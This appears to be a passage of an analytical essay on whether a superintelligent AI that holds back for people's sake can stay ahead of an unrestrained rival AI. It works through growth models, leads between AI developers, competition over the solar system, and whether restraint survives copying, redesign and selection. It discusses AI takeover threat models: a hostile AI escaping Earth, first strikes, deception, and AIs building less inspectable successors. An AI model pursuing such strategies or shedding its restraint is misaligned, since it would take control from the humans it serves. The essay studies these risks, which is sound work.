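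The remaining objection is that R becomes less competitive when people overrule it by mistake. R can make this less frequent by asking for broad instructions in advance and explaining the likely consequences of a veto. It would probably also help if people vetoed only decisions that directly affect them and left R to compete elsewhere. But Christiano concedes that users may be unable to tell whether they are in control of a situation. Users who can't tell may veto actions that would have kept them in control and approve others that won't.

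### Competition that harms everyone

Carlsmith thinks that discussions of competition often confuse two problems. One is negative-sum competition, such as an arms race, which leaves every participant worse off than they would be under some available alternative. The other is competition that puts good values at a disadvantage, which can happen even when nothing is wasted.

The difference matters because coordination can solve the first problem. Everyone has a reason to agree to stop the waste, and better technology may make such agreements easier to keep. If U wants to build paperclips, it has as much reason as R to avoid a wasteful war. But if U's values give it an advantage in the contest, it gains nothing by giving that advantage up. A locust is the extreme case, because it may enjoy the arms race.

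Carlsmith lists ways in which good values might be at a disadvantage, several of which already apply to R: moral constraints, the need to protect fragile people, the effort of controlling what successors value, the time that reflection and caution take, and rivals whose values are easier to persuade people of. Many of these are also on Christiano's list. Carlsmith adds that the most competitive strategy may itself cause suffering, exploitation or tyranny. R can't run a more productive economy on forced labour and make up for it afterwards. Dai had described a computational version, in which the most efficient way to gain resources involves running programs that suffer. He added that an unaligned AI might include the suffering deliberately, so that nobody with a conscience could copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible. If it were, U could stop R from copying even strategies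 that don't need suffering to be efficient.

Carlsmith admits that his argument is somewhat unfair because he chooses the rival. It would be astonishing if no possible set of values had any advantage over good ones. A rival with moral constraints of its own, or with vulnerable creatures to protect, would lose the advantages on the list that come from lacking them. U forgoes nothing by definition, so R faces something close to the worst case. A real competitor, built by a company or a government with its own laws and citizens, might share several of R's handicaps.

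A comment on *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* helps explain why people disagree so much about strategy-stealing. It distinguishes two kinds of values: goals that needn't affect how an agent survives, like a wish for paperclips, and strategies by which an agent survives and spreads, like the traditions of a culture. An agent can postpone acting on the first kind. Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer that behave identically until the contest is over, when one makes paperclips and the other makes whatever it thinks best. Restraint is mostly of the second kind, because it governs how R behaves during the contest.

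### What R can copy

R can copy U most easily when its restraint is to reserve places or resources for people. If R leaves the Earth alone, it can still use U's methods everywhere else. It can also set aside a percentage of its resources for people and still copy U, provided that it can reinvest the rest as efficiently as U does. Both cases are close to Christiano's picture of two businesses that differ only in who gets the money.

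A restrained AI that waits for consent can still copy an unrestrained rival's strategy, but only after a delay. The delay hardly matters if the strategy works as well next year as it does today, but it could be fatal if only the first to use the strategy benefits, as with claiming the best site for launching ships.

Protecting people doesn't stop a restrained AI from copying the way an unrestrained rival grows. But the restrained AI can't make threats equivalent to its rival's unless the rival also cares about something fragile. Threatening the rival's machines would achieve little if the rival could restore itself from a backup.

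R can't copy a strategy that depends on methods it refuses to use, such as lying, even if it sees exactly how U profits from them. However, the strategy-stealing assumption requires only an analogous strategy that gains about as much, and R may often have one. If U wins allies by deceiving them, R could win them by opening its records to inspection, which U can't safely do while it is lying. If U forces people to work, R could pay them or build machines to do the work. These substitutes would probably be good enough in most cases, since R can do much worse than U in a single contest and keep most of its lead.

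A first strike is harder to replace, because no peaceful strategy removes a rival so completely. Christiano observes that a large majority can stop a minority's bad behaviour instead of copying it. R could use its larger share to watch U's shipyards, refuse to trade with U and intercept any weapons U launches. None of this requires R to attack first, but it would take constant effort, and U would need to get past R only once.

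A limit on R's overall growth is worse, because R can't get around it by switching methods. Even if R knows exactly how U doubles its resources every year, copying U would break the limit, and so would any other strategy that worked as quickly.

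## Whether a head start survives slower growth

Some of R's restraints make it grow more slowly than U. With a large enough lead, R could still stay ahead for centuries. Whether it stays ahead permanently depends largely on how long growth lasts.

If both AIs grow exponentially, the ratio of their resources after t years is

R(t) / U(t) = (R₀ / U₀) × e^(−Δg·t),

where R₀ and U₀ are their starting resources and Δg is the growth gap, meaning U's yearly growth rate minus R's. R starts with nine times as much as U, so the two are level when e^(Δg·t) = 9, which takes ln 9 / Δg years, or about 2.2 / Δg. A gap of one percentage point gives R the 220 years worked out earlier, and a gap of ten points gives it only 22.

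The time U needs to catch up grows much more slowly than R's lead. If R started with 99% of resources instead of 90%, its lead would be eleven times as large, but U would still catch up in about 460 years. Halving the growth gap would delay U nearly as much.

In a fast-growing economy, even a small percentage handicap produces a wide gap in growth rates. Suppose R starts with a 9:1 lead in resources, but U doubles its resources every year while R grows 5% slower, doubling 0.95 times a year. Their continuous growth rates then differ by 0.05 × ln 2, or about 3.5 percentage points, and U catches up after about 63 years. But if growth stops after 30 years, U has doubled 30 times and R 28.5 times. R's lead has then shrunk to about 3.2:1, which leaves it with about 76% of their combined resources.

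If R grows slower than U by a fraction f, then after U has doubled n times, R's lead is 9 × 2^(−fn). The lead depends on how many times U has doubled, not on how long that took. If f were 0.05 and U doubled every month, R would lose its lead in about 63 months.

Physics limits the number of doublings. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an economy that started at our size could double its energy supply about 44 times before using all the Sun's light. With a 5% handicap, R would end that period with about 66% of the resources. With a 7% handicap, it would end roughly level with U. If R stopped for one month in every twelve to consult people, it would grow about 8% slower and finish with about 41%. Energy is only a rough measure of resources, since better technology gets more out of each watt, but R can tolerate a handicap of a few per cent while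 both AIs are confined to the solar system.

Exponential growth can't continue for long among the stars. Ships can't travel faster than light, so the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and travel speed starts to matter more than reproduction speed.

### When bigger economies grow faster

The formula assumes that R's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. If larger economies grow faster, a head start can widen by itself. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. As long as they all grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson argues that advanced AI could change this by letting an economy turn output directly into more labour, in the form of chips and robots, which produces more output and then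 more labour. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising.

Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. An economy that follows this equation has a growth rate of kY, so it grows twice as fast whenever it is twice as large, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

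Suppose R and U both follow this path with the same k and don't trade with each other. If R's first doubling takes one year, U's takes nine.

| Time | R's resources | U's resources | R's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 year | 180 | 10.6 | 94.4% |
| 1.5 years | 360 | 10.9 | 97.1% |
| 1.9 years | 1,800 | 11.2 | 99.4% |

The equation makes R infinitely large after two years, so something has to slow R's growth before then. But R only has to grow twentyfold to leave U with less than 1%.

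Without restraint, R's growth rate in this scenario would start at nine times U's, so R's lead would keep widening as long as restraint reduced its ability to turn output into growth by less than eight-ninths (about 89%). If the growth rate rose much more slowly, by 7% with each doubling of output, the handicap would have to be below about 20% for R's lead to widen. With ordinary exponential growth, any permanent handicap eventually eliminates any lead.

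It is uncertain whether growth would behave like this. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* that world economic growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, but growth per person in the leading economies has been constant for the last 150 years. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed growth up much.

Outgrowing U would suit R because R could reduce U to a tiny share without breaking its rule against striking first. But Forethought deliberately leaves out military responses, and as its share shrank, U would have a reason to attack while it still could.

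### Trade and copied technology

Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with the rest, the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. R already has 90%, so it would stay ahead even if all its rivals combined.

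A large economy may still depend on a small one for something essential. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of total output would still lead after such a shock, and could use that to negotiate better terms. A few weeks of lost growth might seem a small loss if the economy were doubling every few weeks. R could probably withstand the same loss, but people who depended on R's factories for food or medicine might not accept it.

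Of the ways rivals could catch up, Forethought takes copying most seriously. Followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. Even an announcement can help followers. When OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model improved with more computing time, it made similar systems much easier for others to build.

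Copying could again let U catch up with R, and sooner than before. If U always gets R's technology, both AIs can speed up together, and R's size no longer makes it grow faster than U. With a 5% handicap, R still loses 5% of every doubling, as before, but the doublings come more and more quickly. If the first took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, U would make up a ninefold deficit in just under ten years instead of 63.

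R would also find it hard to stop the copying. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete fiercely to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might direct German workers building robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more there. The US government could block these sales, but that would take a huge effort and would offend people who value freedom and trade with other democracies. R's people might have the same objections. If R lets them run their own affairs, some will sell machines to U or publish what they know. R can keep its own discoveries secret, and fewer would leak if only AIs did the research, but R can't completely control what leaves a free economy.

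A group that has outgrown everyone else can also split. In another of Davidson's examples, 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology, binding commitments or a government able to prevent breakaways could solve the problem. R doesn't face this problem while it remains a single agent.

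Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He also considers a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI. If it owned $1 trillion of machinery and could double that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. Davidson thinks this unlikely, but it shows how a large lead in resources can disappear if a smaller rival has better technology.

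### How large leads are today

Leads among AI developers today look smaller than R's nine-to-one lead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, lag behind the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers. If a restrained superintelligence were a closed model, this lag would suggest how soon people outside the company could have an equally capable model with the restraint removed.

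*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real lag could be longer.

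To turn months into a difference in ability, we need to know how fast AI is improving. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 93 days is about 0.85 doublings, so the leading closed model has a time horizon about 1.8 times as long. Ergo's lag corresponds to a factor of about three.

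Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or a factor of about 2.2 at the same rate. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Eight to ten months would be a factor of roughly five to seven.

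These factors are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change that small would keep the 1.8 between about 1.7 and 1.9. But two tenfold increases in time horizon needn't be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

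Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that time horizons predict performance on real work. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the tasks AI manages inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those it manages inside Google. He also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. If real ability is doubling more slowly, a three-month lead gives an advantage of less than a factor of 1.8.

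A lead in ability isn't the same as a lead in resources. If R had only 1.8 times U's resources and grew 5% slower, U would catch up after 17 doublings instead of 63, long before either could use all the Sun's light.

A small lead could also grow quickly once AI does most AI research. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats this as a possible route to overwhelming military superiority. It notes that no fixed threshold separates superintelligence from what comes before, so reaching some level a week early wouldn't by itself be decisive. The size of the gap matters, and a follower that stays nearly as capable as the leader probably won't lose its power.

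Some evidence suggests that AI research is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a report by METR on the AI company Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to three times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. If a leader kept up the doubled speed for a year while its follower stayed at the old one, a three-month lead would grow to fifteen months, measured at the old pace.

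So far followers seem to have sped up too. In Raschka's data, major open-weight releases lagged by 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These lags haven't grown steadily, so the leaders don't seem to be pulling steadily away. But the same lag in days means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If time horizons were doubling half as fast, a 93-day lead would make them only about 1.3 times as long.

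In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and a shortage of computing power could still slow it down. He expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster even without further acceleration. Each month of lead would then be worth more, but the leader might not be able to keep it.

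### Earth, the solar system and the stars

Competition for the long-term future could have three stages. Rivals would first compete on Earth, where whoever had the most capable AI, or the best self-copying machines, might gain control of everything. If nobody won on Earth, they would compete for the Sun's energy, and if there was still no winner, they would compete for the stars.

R's restraint puts it at the greatest disadvantage in the first stage. The Earth receives about 10,000 times as much energy in sunlight as humanity uses, so energy use can double only about 13 times before reaching that limit. Using most of that sunlight would mean taking it from people, which U would do and R would not. If U became dominant on Earth while R was still leaving room for farms and forests, R would never reach the larger scale at which sparing the Earth makes little difference.

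In the second stage, more than two billion times as much energy is available. Forethought argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming this energy. Suppose that better technology has given a country 90% of world output. Once technology reaches its limits, the others catch up and the lead fades. If the country has already claimed 90% of the solar system, it keeps its lead, because the others cannot gain those resources by copying its technology. R might make its own 90% share permanent in the same way, as long as its people let it claim resources in time.

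It's less clear whether the first to start building large solar collectors would win outright. Collectors can power the mines and factories that make more collectors, so most of the building happens near the end. In Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 plan for taking Mercury apart, mining takes 31 years, and 99% of the material comes out in the last four. A rival that started several years late might have almost nothing by the time the leader finished. The leader could also build close to the Sun and shade any collectors farther out, and it might pass off its first steps as ordinary asteroid mining.

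The argument against an outright win is that no rival able to build collectors would wait for years while another expanded. Self-copying machines would work on Earth too, so every rival that had them would already be growing as fast as it could. If two rivals double at the same rate, the one that starts late stays behind by a fixed factor. With yearly doubling and equal starting sizes, a rival that starts a year late gets half as much as the leader, or a third of the total. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system or would get only 60%.

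Much of the disagreement is over how many doublings a late starter misses. Suppose a restrained superintelligence, R, has 90 units of industry and an unrestrained rival, U, has 10. Both can double their industry in space every month, but U starts at once while R waits for people's permission. After four months U has 160 units to R's 90. If R then starts and both grow at the same rate until they have claimed all the sunlight, U ends up with 64% of it. If permission takes a year, R ends up with about 0.2%. R could avoid this by asking for permission years before the machines were ready.

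Much of the third stage may depend on the second. Whoever controls the Sun's energy can launch faster ships and perhaps stop anyone else from launching. Forethought thinks a country with more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources could plausibly go on to control everything beyond it.

### If the restrained AI stays on Earth

R might never go into space. Otto Barten points out in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* that a friendly AI would probably answer to a company, a police force, an army or a government. The people in charge might oppose settling space, or their organisation's remit might not cover it. If a hostile AI then escaped from Earth, it could attack the planet with a laser beam wider than Earth itself, or steer an asteroid into it. An AI that had stayed on Earth probably couldn't stop either attack.

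Barten generalises this into a condition for successful defence. If resources can be used to build a decisive weapon, defenders must mobilise enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build with what remains.

This might be demanding. Suppose one unit of resources used for defence can stop b units used for attack. R then needs to mobilise at least 1 / (1 + b) of all the resources within U's reach. If attack and defence are equally efficient, R needs half. If defence is five times as efficient, R needs a sixth. An AI that could use only the sunlight reaching the Earth would have about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so its defences would have to be about 2.2 billion times as efficient as U's weapons.

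A reader replied to Barten that large structures in space are easy to destroy. Tiny pieces of debris can wreck a satellite, and a giant laser would probably need a thin, very wide structure to focus its beam. An AI on Earth might collapse that structure with a single projectile, using a small fraction of the resources needed to build the laser. The reader expected Earth to have the advantage at first, and to lose it only once the AI in space had far more energy. Barten tended to agree, but answered that a hostile AI could build its weapon farther out, with enough resources to overcome this weakness.

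The reply helps R less than it would help an AI with fewer scruples. An unfinished laser may look much like a solar power station, and shooting at it before it fires would be a first strike. If R waits until it is sure, Earth's advantage may be gone. R's restraint still allows it to watch and intercept, but not to destroy the laser in time, unless its people count building one as an attack.

R could meet Barten's condition more easily by working in space and leaving only the Earth untouched. Even if people wanted most of the solar system left untouched too, R might still meet it by guarding those resources, which would keep U from building weapons out of asteroids. R would need permission to patrol them and enough machines already in place to do it.

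Barten adds a version of the condition for science. If a discovery could lead to a decisive weapon, defenders must invent enough to withstand any weapon that could be built using discoveries they haven't made. R can estimate how much sunlight it leaves unused, but it has no comparable way to measure how much physics it has left undiscovered. To be safe, it might have to investigate weapons that its people would rather nobody understood. If they told it to stop, it would have to hope that U didn't find a decisive weapon by continuing the same research.

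## Whether restraint survives copying and redesign

So far we have assumed that R stays the same AI as it grows. But its copies and successors might lose their restraint, and that would be a defeat no matter how much they owned.

### Why restraint might evolve away

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, which dates from 2004, Bostrom describes how competition could eliminate most of what makes life worth living. He mainly has in mind uploads, human minds running as software, but the argument applies equally to AIs. It has four steps:

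1. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly, so their population could double within days. The economy couldn't grow that fast, and average income would fall to roughly what an upload needs to survive.
2. At that level, anything an upload does for its own sake leaves it with fewer copies. An upload that does its own arithmetic for pleasure is less efficient than one that buys arithmetic from a specialised program.
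3. Uploads that care only about multiplying therefore make up more and more of the population, even if they start as a small minority.
4. To prevent this, somebody must either stop such uploads from arising or change the rules so that they no longer have an advantage.

An AI that leaves land and sunlight to people is in much the same position as the upload that enjoys arithmetic. But the argument holds only if the most competitive minds would lack what we value, and Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason either to believe or to doubt that they would.

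He doubts that anyone could stop such minds from arising. Technology could prevent random copying errors, but not changes from learning, adding new abilities or combining parts of different minds. Some people alive today would also happily give up their leisure to have more copies, so ruthless variants already exist. This last point applies less to R's own copies, because they all descend from one AI with one set of goals.

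Bostrom considers changing the rules more promising. A government could tax the ruthless uploads and subsidise the others. R could similarly supply machines inside its own territory only to copies that pass a test of restraint. But if such a policy makes a local power less productive, rival powers will outgrow it, and selection will resume among the powers themselves. Powers that see this coming may abandon their values before anyone overtakes them. This is why Bostrom thinks a singleton is needed, though Assadi thinks strong agreements between several powers might be enough.

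Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from the way companies compete. It assumes that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may come to dominate AI development. By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A careful company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less careful one might tell its AI not to get caught. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will tend to do better. Other companies then copy it. AIs could modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so changes that take a biological species millennia might take an AI population very little time.

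Hendrycks argues that although designers decide what to build, competition largely determines their choices. A company that removes selfishness from its AIs may make them less competitive, and other companies will keep building selfish ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI that helps develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. This counts as selfish behavior because people can no longer see how the new AIs work. If U were catching up, R might face the same choice and be tempted to build a more capable successor whose goals were harder to inspect.

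This is good evidence that R would be under pressure, but R doesn't have to abandon its restraint. A company that drops a scruple to stay in business still gets what it wanted, but R would consider the same choice a failure. Hendrycks acknowledges that selection could be weak if AIs adapted slowly, didn't differ much or had little competition. R has little control over U, but it may be able to keep its own copies from differing.

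### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that shows why differences between copies matter so much. It gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. For restraint, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄.

The terms are:

- **z** is how restrained a copy is, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and **Δz̄** is the change in the average copy's restraint over one generation.
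- **w** is a copy's fitness, meaning the number of successors it leaves, and **w̄** is the average fitness.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and restraint. It is positive if more restrained copies tend to leave more successors and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- **Δz** is the average restraint of a copy's successors minus the copy's own. **E(w × Δz)** is the average of w × Δz over all the copies, so a copy with many successors counts for more.

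The first half of the equation measures selection, and the second half measures how far successors differ from the AIs they came from.

Suppose R has 100 copies, of which 90 are fully restrained and 10 have lost their restraint. Each restrained copy leaves two successors like itself, and each unrestrained copy leaves three. Average restraint (z) is 0.9 and average fitness (w) is 2.1. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 1.8 − 1.89 = −0.09. Dividing by 2.1 gives a change in average restraint of about −0.043. We can check this by counting the successors. Of the 210, 180 are restrained, so average restraint falls from 0.9 to about 0.857.

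Now suppose all 100 copies are fully restrained. Some may still leave more successors than others, perhaps because they run on better machines, but these differences can't be associated with restraint because every copy is equally restrained. The covariance between restraint and number of successors is therefore zero, and selection on restraint stops.

Restraint can still disappear through the second half of the equation, the change from each system to its successor. If every successor were 1% less restrained than its predecessor, restraint would fall by half in about 69 generations, even without competition between the copies. R needs its successors to be as restrained as each other and as the original.

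### Faithful copies needn't evolve

Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) uses the equation without its second half to answer the claim that natural selection must continue wherever replicators compete for limited resources. Yudkowsky asks how much selection there would be. Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off new corporations, but the offspring don't resemble their parents closely enough for selection to add up over many generations. DNA, by contrast, picks up only about one error per 100 million bases in each generation, so a useful gene has time to spread and other genes have time to build on it.

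Covariance also depends on how widely a trait varies. Even if fitness correlates perfectly with restraint, selection has little effect when all the copies are almost equally restrained. Yudkowsky mentions a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-replicating nanodevices so that changing a single bit would scramble everything. A random mutation would then almost certainly produce a device that doesn't work.

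Some errors might be passed on without any change to the instructions, as when a badly assembled arm assembles other arms just as badly. In Yudkowsky's example, such an error lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. Its descendants would need about 100 million generations, or some 3,000 years of uninterrupted doubling, to double in number relative to the rest. Even if each device were a single atom, about 270 doublings would use up all the atoms in the visible universe. After that, new devices could appear only as old ones were destroyed, which might happen rarely if the machines were durable.

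### Error correction

R has two standard ways to copy itself accurately. The first is to store several copies of its code and compare them. Suppose that between checks each bit in a stored copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping. With three copies, R can use the majority value for each bit, which is wrong only if that bit has flipped in at least two copies. The chance of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With seven copies, the bit must flip in at least four, and the chance is about 3.5 × 10⁻²³. These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy, so R should store the copies far apart.

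The second is a checksum, a short number that a program computes from a file. R computes one from its original code and another from each new copy. If they differ, R discards the copy and makes a new one. A good 256-bit checksum behaves as if a damaged file were equally likely to produce any of the 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers. The chance that it happens to produce the right one is

1 / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸,

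or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

Suppose that R keeps a copy of itself at each of the roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars in the reachable universe and recopies each one every second for 10 billion years, making about 6 × 10³⁸ copies. Even if every copy contained a random error, the chance that the checksum would miss at least one of the errors is about 5 × 10⁻³⁹. For practical purposes, we can ignore accidental mutation of the stored code. A fault in the checking machinery is a more realistic danger, since the checksum can't protect a copy that skips its checks.

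Hendrycks points out that a competitor might find a weakness that all clones share, which is one reason an agent might prefer its offspring to vary. R could vary its hardware, defences and habits while keeping its goals the same, but only if it can separate its goals from everything else.

### Changes that checksums miss

A checksum can confirm that a copy began with the right code, but R's copies will learn from what happens to them. A copy that spends a thousand years fighting off U's attacks may come to trust outsiders less than one that spends them helping people build cities. R could reset its copies regularly, but they would forget useful lessons along with harmful ones.

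Deliberate redesign is a harder problem because the successor's code is supposed to be different. R has to judge whether a new design has the same goals, and it has no test for this as reliable as comparing two numbers. Suppose each redesign has a 0.1% chance of losing the restraint without anyone noticing. After 1,000 redesigns, the chance that R is still restrained is only about 37%. To be 99% sure of staying restrained through all 1,000, R would have to cut the risk to about 0.001% per redesign. It could also redesign itself less often. Once its technology nears physical limits, R could settle on one design and only copy it, but U would have the most to gain from R's caution before then.

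An ordinary checksum also does not protect against hostile edits. If U removes the restraint from one of R's copies, U can compute a new checksum to match. R would need a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and would have to guard the key and the machines that check the signature.

R's rules can also change in meaning while their wording stays the same. Suppose R must leave room for humans to decide for themselves, and some people then upload their minds and make a million copies each. R's copies have to work out whether the uploads are human, and whether one person's million copies get a million votes. If different copies of R reach different answers, they will vary again even though every checksum matches, and the copies of R whose answer leaves them more resources will tend to grow faster. R could settle such questions centrally, but a copy on the far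 side of the galaxy might wait more than 100,000 years for a reply.

An anonymous commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explains why such changes could matter even if rare. Evolving a complex new organ takes many rounds of selection, but losing a safeguard may take only one. A single nanodevice that had lost its off switch could start an unlimited chain of copying. Restraint could fail in the same way, because an AI needs no new abilities to stop holding back.

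How quickly the altered copies would take over depends on how much restraint slows growth. Suppose that one copy in a million has lost its restraint. R needs about 71 doublings to go from a single copy to one for every star within reach. If the altered copies double 5% faster than the others, there are still only about 12 of them for every million restrained ones by then. A race to settle space could make small differences in speed matter more. If the altered copies double twice as fast, they catch up by the time the restrained ones have doubled 20 times. R can therefore tolerate a few failures if its restraint hardly slows it down, but if it limits its growth everywhere, it has to find and stop every altered copy early.

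### How long goals could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are optimistic that an AI could keep its goals stable, though they don't assume the goals would be good. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), they argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental work people can) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution could store complex values digitally, protect them with error correction, and keep copies in many places so that no local disaster destroyed them all. Only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then interrupt it.

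The exception for intelligent action is large when U is trying to interfere. The longest estimates depend on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and making it strong enough to defend itself. R begins with 90% of resources, so it may meet this condition at first, but it would stop meeting it if U gradually outgrew it.

The goals of today's language models, as far as they have any, are spread across the same billions of numbers as their knowledge and skills. An AI built this way can't simply leave its goals untouched while it improves everything else. R might store an early version of itself and run it to inspect each new design, but the early version might not understand the design. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an extreme safeguard, which is to prevent any reasoning that might change an AI's values, even if this halts progress in philosophy.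 That would be awkward for an AI that also has to invent new technology, because new technology raises new philosophical questions, such as who counts as a person.

R may have less to preserve than most AIs would. It has to preserve its commitment to letting people decide questions about art, justice or the best use of a galaxy, and enough understanding of that commitment to apply it in new circumstances. It doesn't need permanent views of its own on those questions.

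Even if R can keep its goals stable, doing so may put it at a disadvantage. An AI that would accept any powerful successor can try designs that R would have to study first. It can also send copies to places where it can never check on them. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, yet their languages and laws spread further than those of countries that never let anyone leave. If AIs are similar, the most successful ones may keep their original goals fairly well but not perfectly. R can reduce the disadvantage by copying itself more and redesigning itself less, since checking a copy takes almost no effort.

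An AI may also come to value for its own sake something it first pursued as a means. People who pursue money for their family's sake sometimes go on pursuing it when the family has more than enough. R might spend millions of years gathering resources for people to use later, while learning and redesign strengthened whatever made it good at gathering, and it could end up valuing the gathering itself. Hendrycks is wary of arguments that depend on this happening, because they often assume a flaw in an AI's training, and he considers selection a more robust reason for worry. The same process might also help R, since an AI that was honest at first because honesty won it allies could come to value honesty even when it gained nothing from it.

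### Experiments with populations of AI agents

Recent experiments have large language models compete and track which strategies spread. The models are far weaker than R, and most of the experiments test cooperation between agents rather than restraint towards people. The two are related because both require an agent to give up something it could have taken.

The clearest results come from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games. In the first, agents contributed to a fund that benefited everybody. In the second, they had to contribute enough together to avert a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a common resource. The experimenters let successful strategies spread over many generations and averaged the results from the last 100 generations of 100 separate runs. In larger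 groups, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games, and everyone ended up worse off. In groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in the first and third games but not in the second. Competition probably helped in these small groups because one selfish member does a lot of harm to a group of four, so groups without one do noticeably better.

This supports the claim that selection can remove cooperative strategies from a mixed population of AIs. But the experimenters included both selfish and cooperative strategies from the start, and R would try to prevent such differences among its copies. The results are therefore more relevant to R's competition with U than to R's own descendants.

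Selection can also favour cooperation, depending on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents repeatedly chose how much to donate to one another. After each of ten generations, the top half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies with advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

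Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a bias in how new agents rewrote the strategies. In the Price equation, that bias belongs to the second term, and the advantage of successful agents belongs to the first. The market experiment adds a neutral condition without selection to separate the two, so that any trend there must come from how strategies change as agents pass them on. Its agents also don't know the market's rules, so they can't plan around the selection. R would have to separate the two effects in its own population as well, because it can deal with selection by making its copies identical but can deal with a bias in redesign only by improving how it designs successors.

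Punishing defectors can stop them from taking over. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents played ten rounds of the Diner's Dilemma, in which people who split a restaurant bill equally are tempted to order expensive dishes. Agents could imitate others that did better. Without explicit penalties, defectors took over by the second round. When defectors faced harsher penalties, the population moved to cooperation. The models followed their assigned strategies with 100% accuracy, so the experiment mainly tested the strategies rather than the models' own inclinations. It still illustrates Bostrom's second remedy, because the experimenters changed which strategy did best without changing the agents.

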